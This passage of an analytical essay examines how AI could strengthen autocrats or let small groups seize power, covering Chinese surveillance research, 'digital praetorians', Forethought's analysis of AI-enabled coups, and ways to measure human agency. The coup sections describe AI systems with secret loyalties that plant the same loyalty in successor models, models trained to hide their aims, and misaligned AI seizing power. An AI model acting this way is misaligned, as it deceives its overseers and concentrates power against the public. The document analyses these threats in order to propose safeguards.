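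Zero Trust also looked for the kind of wrongdoing that leaves records. Coup plotters leave records too because they have to talk to each other, so surveillance of their phones and meetings should make plotting much riskier. But a soldier who decides on the day not to fire into a crowd leaves no record of that decision beforehand, and he may not have known the day before that he would refuse. Monitoring should therefore protect a ruler better against conspiracies than against sudden refusals, which have decided many revolts.

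### Watching everyone else

Watching a whole population used to take a great many people. In its last years, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and roughly 190,000 informants to watch about 16 million inhabitants, or about one watcher for every 60 people. The economist Lionel Page, who gives these figures in *AI and democracy* (2026), argues that AI would let a totalitarian state assign an agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

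The most careful evidence on whether AI surveillance works comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. It compared these with contracts in which local police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies, drawn from nearly three million government purchasing contracts.

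Unrest led the police to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases had hardly changed before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

Places with more unrest may differ from quieter ones in other ways, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, but the method splits the data at random and the result varies with the split. Over 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the original one.

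It is harder to establish whether the purchases then suppress unrest, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather again. They found that conditions that tend to bring people onto the streets produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already built up more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, made no such difference. This is good evidence that the reduction came from police use and not from local wealth or a general taste for technology.

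Some of the apparent fall in unrest could reflect less reporting, if police with better surveillance also keep protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and that counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar.

The research found that police agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer officers and shifted their recruitment towards skilled desk jobs. The state came to need fewer officers on the street and a larger share of staff who could operate the system.

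The study also complicates Bryan Caplan's argument that totalitarian economies are uncreative and fall behind, because in the industry it examined, government spending on repression funded innovation. Within two years of winning its first politically motivated police contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for ordinary commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. This doesn't refute Caplan, since the study covers one industry in a country he no longer regarded as totalitarian. But a regime that needs surveillance technology may have a reason to protect the companies that make it.

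Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. The protests they counted were mostly local, and reducing such protests falls far short of stopping an uprising.

Outside China the evidence is much looser. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), by Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi, reports that the average digital repression score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and that the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. It says that in 2021 the main users of AI for repression were a small number of repressive states, with China at the forefront, and that many more states have the technology now because running the models has become much cheaper. The news outlet The Insider lists Russia, Iran, North Korea, Turkey and Belarus alongside China among the states building AI into their systems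 of control.

Feldstein and Joshi have no doubt that AI is a big factor in the rise in digital repression. Their scores can't show this, though, because they also cover internet shutdowns and disinformation, which don't require AI. Scores also rose in countries such as the United States, Argentina and Italy, where politics may explain much of the increase. The figures support little more than the claim that digital repression is growing while AI spreads.

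Dictatorships are not the only states with the tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems:

| System | Country |
|---|---|
| Flock Safety's number-plate readers | United States |
| Live facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands |
| Lavender | Israel |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China |
| Sfera | Russia |

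They traced each one through ten stages, from the original idea to its present state, using procurement notices, technical audits and investigative reporting. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and dictatorships, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to vary a great deal between the two. The features included administrative data pooled for police use, rules too weak to deter misuse, and categories that single out members of vulnerable groups.

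Sania and colleagues found that several safeguards relied on a person to check what the system produced, and that these people often didn't follow the procedure. This matters because a ruler's dependence on people is a restraint only if some of them are willing to refuse. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen restrains a ruler no more than a machine would. The study covers only six cases, chosen from systems with enough public documentation in English to study, so it can't show how common these failures are.

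### Changing people's minds

A ruler whose subjects agree with him needs fewer guards, and AI might help to persuade them. A dictator can openly require schoolchildren, soldiers and civil servants to sit through persuasive conversations with a chatbot, much as communist parties required political study sessions. These conversations might not work. Someone whose brother is in prison may be hard to win over, and someone who knows that the state is listening has good reason to pretend to agree. Even very good propaganda would only make disobedience rarer, so the ruler would still need people to deal with the rest.

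### The argument for replacement

If a machine does a job, nobody in that job can betray the ruler. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, and that she likes this because "they won't get arrested, and the police won't search their homes." They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when she ran onto the set of a Russian television news programme with an anti-war sign.

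Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* puts the general case. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, which spreads power through society even under a dictator. Advanced AI would make it technically possible to replace all of them with systems loyal to whoever is in charge. Forethought's main concern is how someone could seize power this way. Applied to a ruler who already has it, the reasoning goes like this:

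1. AI can do all the work for which the ruler now needs people, including the use of force.
2. The AI does what the ruler wants.
3. Nobody else can take control of it, switch it off or secretly change what it does.
4. The ruler therefore needs nobody whose refusal could bring him down.

The conclusion follows, at least for dangers from a regime's own servants, but only if all three premises hold at once and apply to the army and the police in particular. A ruler who has automated the tax offices but still relies on human soldiers can fall to a coup.

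Russia's digital development minister told a forum in Moscow in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that autonomous AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. These are only promises, and they mostly concern office work, but they show that rulers find the idea of replacing officials with AI attractive.

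### Whether AI can do the work

Jie (Jason) Lian (2026) objects in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing". A camera can identify a protester, but someone has to arrest him, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey. This is true today. Police forces are made up of people, and the Chinese agencies that bought facial recognition kept hiring officers, though fewer of them.

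The strength of the last-mile problem as an objection to the long-run argument depends on how good robots and armed drones become. A machine that can kill a person in a field is much easier to build than one that can search a block of flats, identify a wanted man and bring him in alive. A ruler who is content to kill may therefore be able to do without human enforcers sooner than one who wants to keep order with moderate violence. The last-mile problem does limit AI now, but engineers may remove that limit within the next few decades.

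People who fear the state hide what they think, so the more a regime represses them, the less it can learn from what they write. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study that tests this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" on Chinese censorship. In the study, AI censors were less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Their accuracy fell further during crises, when people start to show their true preferences. More data did not easily solve the problem.

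A ruler's censorship AI works best when little is happening and gets worse when he needs it most. But it judges what people choose to write in public. A regime that can also see whom they meet, what they buy and what they tell an AI assistant in private has other evidence, much of which is harder to fake.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that rulers would face a dilemma even with plentiful data. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for labeling someone a risk. A low threshold flags innocent people and angers them, while a high one misses real opponents.

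When opponents are rare, even an accurate system can flag far more innocent people than opponents. In a hypothetical country of 50 million adults, 5,000 are organising against the regime. If the system catches 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it finds 4,950 organisers and about 500,000 innocent people, so roughly one suspect in a hundred is an organiser. A higher threshold might wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000 but catch only 60% of the organisers. The list would then shrink to 3,000 organisers and about 5,000 innocent people, but the system would miss 2,000 organisers.

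People also change their behaviour, and Anastasopoulos and Lian mention wearing masks, using coded language and moving from public posts to private chats. Local officials manipulate the figures because their superiors judge them on how calm their district is. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the result in China is "threshold whiplash", in which the state tightens control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is the end of the zero-Covid policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns rigidly for nearly three years, protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and on 7 December the central government announced a sweeping relaxation.

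No amount of engineering removes the trade-off between accusing innocent people and missing guilty ones, but it can make both errors much less common. A ruler only needs a system that is better than a network of informants, who made both errors too. The zero-Covid episode is also an odd example of this problem. The trouble came from officials who applied a policy too harshly for too long, and hardly at all from an algorithm with a badly chosen threshold. The state stayed in power after it retreated from the policy.

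A more fundamental reason to doubt that the calibration dilemma would protect people from a fully automated regime is that it mainly constrains a ruler who needs the cooperation of the people he monitors. Arresting 500,000 innocent people is difficult and risky today because it takes a vast number of police and because the victims have relatives in the army and the ministries. If machines did the arresting, the ruler would need fewer police, and the victims' relatives would matter much less. A government that didn't depend on its citizens' taxes would have even less reason to avoid such arrests.

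Citizens can also use AI, which makes the ruler's work harder. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because nobody restrains how they use it. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) describes activists who are learning to use AI to compete on more equal terms.

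Page gives two examples of what ordinary people might gain from AI. In an experiment with around 3,000 participants, people who used AI to research political questions got better at telling true information from false, about as much as those who used a normal internet search. In Brazil, activists started a project in 2016 to check the expense claims of members of parliament automatically. Their software, Rosie, identifies suspicious claims and publishes them. The Carnegie Endowment describes more dramatic cases, in which leaders lost power. In Hungary, exposure of corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media accounts forced their leaders from office.

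These examples can be generalised only so far. Hungary still had elections that the government could lose, and Brazil is a democracy. In Nepal and Bangladesh the technology was mostly phones and social media, so those cases provide evidence about organising crowds but little about AI. Knowing more and organising faster help people who can vote, or who face soldiers capable of changing their minds. A well-informed crowd facing machines that will fire on command is in a much worse position. A state can also decide which AI models its citizens may use, and it can read what they ask those models.

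### Whether AI obeys the ruler

Dictators keep their officials in line with rewards and fear, which is mainly what selectorate theory is about. Neither method has an obvious counterpart for an AI system, which has no pension to lose and no family to threaten. Scott Veitch (2025), a law professor, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the threat of punishment neither motivates autonomous AI nor restrains it. He thinks such systems are moving entirely beyond the law's reach, and that authoritarian states are as exposed to this as democracies. He compares the problem to air pollution, which even an autocratic government cannot stop from blowing across its borders.

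The natural reply is that an aligned system would obey the ruler without threats, and more reliably than people who are paid or terrorised. So claiming that the AI would obey means claiming that someone has solved alignment on the ruler's behalf. Veitch's pollution analogy assumes the opposite. The analogy is also weaker than he suggests for systems a state runs itself, because the state can shut down a data centre but can't stop the wind. His better point is that AI gets harder to withdraw as governments build it into their basic functions. A ruler who discovered that his automated police had gone wrong might by then have no other police to use.

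His objection also shows what a ruler gives up by replacing human officials with AI. A general who turns out to hate the ruler may still obey out of fear, but the ruler has no such fallback if he misjudges an AI.

A ruler who relies on AI would also face different failures. Officials have different motives, so they rarely all refuse orders at once, although something close to that happened in 1989. Copies of one model share its flaws, so a ruler served by them might meet no disobedience for years and then lose power because the same fault appeared in every copy at once. He could reduce this risk by using several different models to monitor each other, but he would then have more systems to check and need more people who understand them.

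An obedient AI could ease the problem of bad advice, since it has no career to protect and could tell the ruler that his war is going badly. But a ruler who punished honest advisers may well prefer a model that agrees with him, and developers can supply one.

### Whether anyone else controls it

Gunitsky and Schneier put most weight on another danger, the ruler's dependence on the engineers and data scientists who build, maintain and retrain his AI systems. Their work is too technical for him to judge, so by automating his state he replaces many unreliable people with a smaller group that he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call this group "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and in the late second century auctioned off the empire.

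Engineers who run a surveillance system can threaten a ruler without weapons, because they choose which information reaches him and how it is presented. They can change which threats the system flags, or whom it marks for arrest, without anyone in the palace noticing. When Yevgeny Prigozhin marched his mercenaries towards Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services for information. A future ruler would get such warnings through software. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the alerts by a few hours, or make a recognition system fail at a critical moment. The Praetorian Guard brought down Nero in a similar way, by abandoning him for a rival.

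Russia already treats its IT specialists with care. When they began to flee after February 2022, the Kremlin exempted their companies from taxes, subsidised their mortgages and let them defer military service. Seven months later, when it mobilised reservists for the war, it exempted IT specialists entirely. It had to be generous to so many because, as Gunitsky explains, a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need and can't train new ones quickly, so it has to hold on to the whole pool.

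This shows that programmers are scarce, but not necessarily that they are powerful. The Kremlin was trying to stop them from leaving, and there is no sign that it feared a plot. Engineers can disable a ruler's surveillance, but unlike guardsmen, they need someone with troops to replace him, or control of the troops if those are machines. A ruler should therefore worry about the few engineers who could change whom the machines obey. Rulers have long had rival secret police forces spy on each other, and they could do the same with engineering teams.

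The simplified model of supporters and revenue fits this case well. If a hundred engineers could hand the state to a rival, they would be worth an enormous sum to that rival, and the ruler would have to match it. The ruler could pay them much less if they could only cause trouble.

Most autocracies also have to rent the most advanced AI from abroad because they cannot build it themselves. This is true even of the United Arab Emirates, which has very ambitious plans. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate its flagship project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, so American law will apply to the people running it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everybody until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

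Relying on foreigners can also make a ruler safer. Gunitsky notes that foreign guards are the oldest protection against coups. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company owned by the American Erik Prince for a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. A foreign guard has no following in the country and no claim to the throne. The same is true of a foreign AI supplier, but another government can order it to stop work, and then the whole service may end at once. A ruler can avoid this by running a model that anyone can download, but he then needs his own chips and engineers, so he again depends on people at home who could turn against him.

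This argument depends on how long AI systems will require human maintenance. Gunitsky expects them to require it for the foreseeable future, though a prominent AI researcher told him in the summer of 2026 that they would soon be fully autonomous. But if AGI arrives, it will eventually be able to do the maintenance too, and the digital praetorians who now do it will lose their jobs along with everyone else.

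Until AI replaces them, a ruler's engineers are in an unusually strong position because they build it. Forethought warns that an AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and the people who train it are best able to put them there. A ruler can't safely dismiss his engineers until he knows that the machines will work without them and obey only him, and he has to take the engineers' word for that.

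## How a few people could gain that much power

A ruler who already commands an army can replace his soldiers with machines at his own pace, but someone who doesn't yet rule must first get control of the machines or of the people who control them. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe three stages: AI helps a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and its position becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A group could get through the first stage and fail at the last. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken charge of the country, and three days later they had lost it.

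The most detailed argument about the first stage is *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025). They think AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as political strategy, weapons research and hacking would threaten established democracies as well as dictatorships.

### Doing without accomplices

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have had almost none. Forethought argues that this is because soldiers in those countries are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter would have to win over many of them before one reported him. Advanced AI could remove the need for soldiers' support if an institution's AI workforce obeys one leader or is secretly loyal to someone, or if a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

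Forethought compares an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI it controls to seize power, with the more familiar fear of an AI takeover, in which misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself. Solving alignment would prevent a takeover but not a coup. If the plotters wrongly believed that their AI was aligned, their coup might succeed until the AI took power from them.

Leaders could acquire an obedient AI workforce before anyone thinks about a coup. Suppose a company trains an AI engineer to follow every legal instruction. Some employees want ethical limits too, but management says these would slow the work. If no law forbids building a hidden loyalty into the next model, the AI engineer will do it when the chief executive asks. An army might also train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Forethought wants developers and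 governments to settle such questions early, in their contracts and in the documents that describe how a model should behave. It recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or insert a hidden loyalty. But the law is least clear in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each accuse the other of acting illegally.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the ministry or army that uses it but acts in the interest of somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Once one generation of models inside the company has such a loyalty, it can build the same loyalty into the next, and eventually into models that run weapons, so inspectors who wait until the army buys those weapons may be too late.

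Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until they can act on them, but in 2025 Forethought still judged such deception basic and easy to discover. It thought that corrupting a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult, partly because it would take so much technical work. If AI does that work, there may be no colleagues to notice. The proposed safeguards include outside audits with access to the model's internal workings and training data, and a rule that different human teams control different stages of development. But an auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the company's may still miss the tampering.

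Exclusive access matters because large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. The leaders of such projects have had to convince these people that the work was at least acceptable. Someone with exclusive access to millions of highly capable AI workers would not have to convince anybody.

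Access to advanced AI could narrow if rising costs drive developers out, a government merges them into one national project, or executives restrict dangerous systems to a handful of people, including themselves. A few companies already dominate the hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

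Sharing access to AI more widely could help prevent this, but it could also give terrorists or hostile states dangerous tools. Forethought therefore proposes giving different people access to different abilities. Strategic advice would be widely available, those who protect critical systems would get cyber tools first, and several government bodies would oversee any weapons research. In a podcast interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A legislature would struggle to check a president if it had to rely on the president's AI to find out what he was doing.

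These dangers reinforce each other. A chief executive with an openly obedient AI workforce can order it to insert hidden loyalties. If the company has a large technical lead over its rivals, it is also far ahead of its auditors, which makes the loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. The safeguards could therefore fail together.

An AI's refusal to help seize power is a better protection against a colonel than against the head of an AI company. Models trained to obey the law might refuse to take part, as a soldier might, and since every copy has the same training, they might all refuse at once. But whoever controls the training can produce a version that doesn't refuse, and companies already keep versions with few restrictions for their own staff.

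Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards. It still expects the safeguards to prevent a good share of attempts, because many people who would take power if it were easy would not work for years to create the opportunity. This argument seems right about opportunists but is less reassuring about people who have spent their careers seeking power.

### An automated army

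Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters managed to keep other forces from intervening. An army would therefore not have to automate completely before its machines became useful to a plotter. Forethought describes four ways in which someone could gain control of enough force, and proposes safeguards for each:

| Danger | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| The machines obey one leader by design | Nobody commands enough of them for a coup, or several officials must approve large operations |
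| The machines secretly obey somebody outside the chain of command | Several independent AI developers supply the armed forces |
| Somebody breaks into the machines | Defenders get the strongest cyber tools first, and several people monitor how they use them |
| Somebody builds a private force in secret | Government bodies oversee weapons research and any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons |

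Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Only human soldiers would then deal with an uprising, and they could still refuse orders, as soldiers have done in many revolts where their refusal decided the outcome.

All but the last of these dangers require armed forces to have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons. They have good reasons to be careful about doing so, but Forethought worries that they would be less careful during a war or when a rival seemed about to pull ahead, and that warnings about a coup would then sound theoretical.

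### Dismantling checks step by step

An elected leader can remove the limits on his power one at a time, without a coup. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. He might first win a large majority with the help of better political advice than his opponents can get, and then use powers that the law already gives him.

Governments have many laws that they rarely enforce because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce them all, but only against his opponents. He could replace civil servants who object, including those at institutions meant to restrain him, such as the electoral commission. An emergency could give him more powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, there may be few people left who can stop him.

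A coup takes place on a particular day and is plainly illegal, so soldiers, judges and citizens know they have to choose a side. Democratic backsliding may take years, and each step can be legal or at least arguably legal. An official who would never help to storm parliament may be willing to open a tax investigation into a newspaper, and if an AI system can open it instead, the leader doesn't need the official's cooperation.

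However, because backsliding is slow, opponents have time to organise and voters have a chance to intervene. Ekiert and Dasanaike (2024) distinguish backsliding, which a country may still halt through elections, from "dictatorial drift", in which executive power becomes so concentrated that no procedure can undo it. Hungary's voters removed a powerful incumbent before their country reached that point. AI might shorten the time a country takes to reach it, and might make it harder to recognise if people get their news and advice from systems that the leader controls.

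Forethought proposes that government AI should never serve a party's interests and that several bodies should oversee its use. These safeguards may not be enough. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* argues that formal checks by legislatures and courts cannot neutralise the danger, because legal systems depend on shared expectations, which a single leader is uniquely placed to shift. If judges expect everyone else to obey the president, giving courts better AI won't help much. However, 80,000 Hours notes that democracies have rarely slid all the way to dictatorship.

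### A company its government cannot do without

The head of an AI company has no army or voters, and according to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns even 1% of the world's income. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains how an AI company might still become powerful. The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. For example, if research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

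The leading company's AI systems might then be so much better than everyone else's that only they could defend against attacks by equally capable systems. The police and the army would depend on that company. Cotra writes that if its AI obeyed the chief executive rather than the government, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the state. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons.

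Cotra proposes two rules, and outsiders would need to verify compliance with both. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, which would prevent exclusive access. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and make it hard for the chief executive to change this secretly. Keeping several companies equally advanced would also help, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

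A reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would take over the AI companies, wholly or in part. The executive branch would then control much of what frontier AI systems aim for. This would keep a chief executive from becoming too powerful, but it would give the same power to a president. Forethought is wary of a single national project for this reason, although it accepts that such a project could reduce racing and improve security. If a national project is unavoidable, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it.

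### How one country could outgrow the rest

A group that controlled even the strongest country would still not control the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how the leading country in AI might come to dominate the others through economic growth, without a war.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. AGI could alter this, because a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. A simple formula for such growth is

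Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leading country produces 60 units a year and everyone else together produces 40. With k = 0.001, the leader starts out growing at 6% a year and the others at 4%. The table compares this with ordinary growth at 5% a year for both.

| Year | Ordinary growth: leader and others | Leader's share | Accelerating growth: leader and others | Leader's share |
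|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 98 and 65 | 60% | 150 and 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 125 and 83 | 60% | 600 and 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 131 and 87 | 60% | 1,500 and 111 | 93% |

By year 15 the leader's economy is growing 60% a year, and before year 17 the formula gives infinite output, so real growth would hit some limit first. The argument therefore works only if growth becomes extremely fast before reaching that limit. Forethought thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for this, and considers it plausible that advanced technology could make it double within weeks. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much at all, and if they are right, the argument fails.

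The leader also needs more than half of the world's output, but the United States produces about a quarter. If the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form the larger economy and grow faster. By the same formula, the US share would then fall from 25% to 10% in ten years. But leading in AI could raise a country's share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

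Every country depends on imports, especially for advanced chips, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought doesn't consider this decisive. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader's share of world output would stay the same, and rapid growth would soon make up the loss. A leader that could survive a break could also threaten one to negotiate better terms.

Forethought takes more seriously the objection that technology would spread to other countries. Copying technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales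 that American companies wanted to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter replied that leaks and spying would decline once AI had replaced human researchers. Human spies can't infiltrate a company that employs no humans. This answers part of the objection, but people could still copy products that the company has sold. The commenter also assumed that the leader would have a sizeable head start and that nobody would attack it or impose a very strong embargo. Rivals who saw themselves becoming irrelevant might well do either, and some of them have nuclear weapons. Forethought sets aside military intervention, so its conclusion is about what is economically possible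 and doesn't address whether other governments would tolerate it.

Space might offer a further advantage. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system's resources would have far more than any other. But Forethought thinks these resources would help a dominant country stay dominant rather than become dominant, unless a moderate lead on Earth were enough to claim nearly all of them.

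If a democracy outgrew the rest of the world economically, power would still be spread among its citizens. It would be more dangerous if a small group also took over that country in a coup. Forethought suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to seize the leading AI country first. A small group in full control of that country could also block exports more easily than a government that has to answer to exporters and voters.

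### The odds for each route

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts numbers on these possibilities. The post, which comes from Forethought's newsletter, gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to about 8%. The main obstacle to these routes is the company's home government, which could notice the danger and step in.

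A few people already run an autocracy, so they need no coup. The Politburo that the Chinese Communist Party chose in 2022 had 24 members, just within the limit. China's main obstacle is that others are ahead in AI. The companies that Cotra names as leaders are all American, and the United States restricts exports of AI chips. The American advantage is not entirely secure, because about 90% of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

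A democratic leader faces courts, legislators, voters and an army that is loyal to the constitution. But if he works with an AI company, he can protect it from the regulators and rivals that could stop it if it acted alone, and it can give him systems that his opponents don't have. This partnership seems more dangerous than a company acting alone.

In *New 80k problem profile*, an announcement of the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar notes that some of those who fear a deliberate seizure of power worry mostly about the head of an AI company, and others mostly about a head of state. Much depends on whether governments would stop a company in time. The order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models in June 2026 showed that the American government is able to intervene, but it is less clear whether it is willing to. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes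 the "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. A government that relies on companies to inspect themselves may not notice in time that one of them has become too powerful, especially if research speeds up as much as Cotra fears, which might leave it only months to do so.

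nonplus gives wide ranges around the estimates, which combine gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The model helps to keep the judgements consistent, but it adds no independent evidence. The 23% is also conditional. Someone who gave superintelligence this century an 80% chance, and solving alignment a 60% chance if it arrived, would put the chance of the whole sequence at about 11%. And a group that ends up controlling the future has kept its power as well as gained it, so the chance that some small group seizes power and later loses it would come on top.

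## What human agency is and how its loss could be measured

When a small group seizes power, everyone else can see who has it. But people could also lose influence over their societies without anyone gaining it, and they might not notice. To tell whether this is happening, we need to define human agency and have a way to measure it.

Human agency means people's practical ability to shape, contest and reverse the decisions that govern their lives and societies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar idea, control, as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then reliably achieve them. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. Under this definition, people can lose control even if no AI gains it. For example, if fake AI-generated evidence floods the courts, judges may no longer be able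 to establish what happened.

### Three levels of agency

Chin and colleagues look separately at individuals, at organised groups such as companies and governments, and at humanity as a whole. In politics, the corresponding questions are how much control people have over their own lives, how much citizens have over their society, and how much humanity has over its future. Control can decline at one level while remaining steady at another.

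Personal and political agency can change separately. Someone in a healthy democracy can hand much of their private life to a chatbot while their country governs itself as well as before. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who repeatedly asked an AI what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its answers word for word. In China after Mao, people gained a good deal of control over their own lives but still could not remove their government.

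Humanity could lose control of its future even if every country were a well-run democracy. Suppose each country hands its army over to AI because its rivals are doing the same. Each electorate may have voted for this and may even have been right to, given what the others were doing. But nobody chose the overall result, and no country can reverse it alone.

A world dictatorship is harder to classify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, and of any realistic way to restore it. Under a world dictator, one person still has that influence. If his influence counts as humanity's, there is no disempowerment at the level of humanity as a whole, although eight billion people have lost their say. A single score for "human control" would hide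 their loss, so it makes more sense to assess each level separately.

Control can also move between levels. A government that restricts free speech gains control at its citizens' expense. But Chin and colleagues point out that one side can lose control without another gaining it. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses paid for through programming interfaces. A fault in one company's models could make many businesses lose control of their work at once, without benefiting anyone.

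### Handing over a task and taking it back

Someone who lets an AI do their taxes has lost no significant agency if they can still correct it, replace it or do the work themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide and institutions that can change the arrangement. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who uses a dog to control the flock without directing each sheep himself.

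Losing a skill doesn't always reduce a person's agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Losing a skill matters more when someone has the right to take a task back but can no longer do it. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which some people worked with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. On fraction problems, they then solved 57%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. Some of that gap may come from the surprise of losing the assistant, and a short trial can't show whether the skill would return with practice.

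Organisations can sometimes reverse course too. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It cut its workforce, later admitted that it had gone too far, and started hiring again. This was possible because plenty of people could still do the job.

Acemoglu and two colleagues (2026) use a theoretical model to show how a society might lose knowledge that it needs. When people learn something, they also add to what everyone knows. An AI that gives good answers weakens their reason to learn, so the common stock of knowledge shrinks. According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI does more harm than good. General knowledge lasts only if people keep learning, so it can also reach a tipping point beyond which it collapses. Better ways of pooling what people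 know make this less likely. Nobody has observed such a collapse, but the model gives a reason to think that better AI might make it harder for people to take tasks back from AI.

### Ballots that settle nothing

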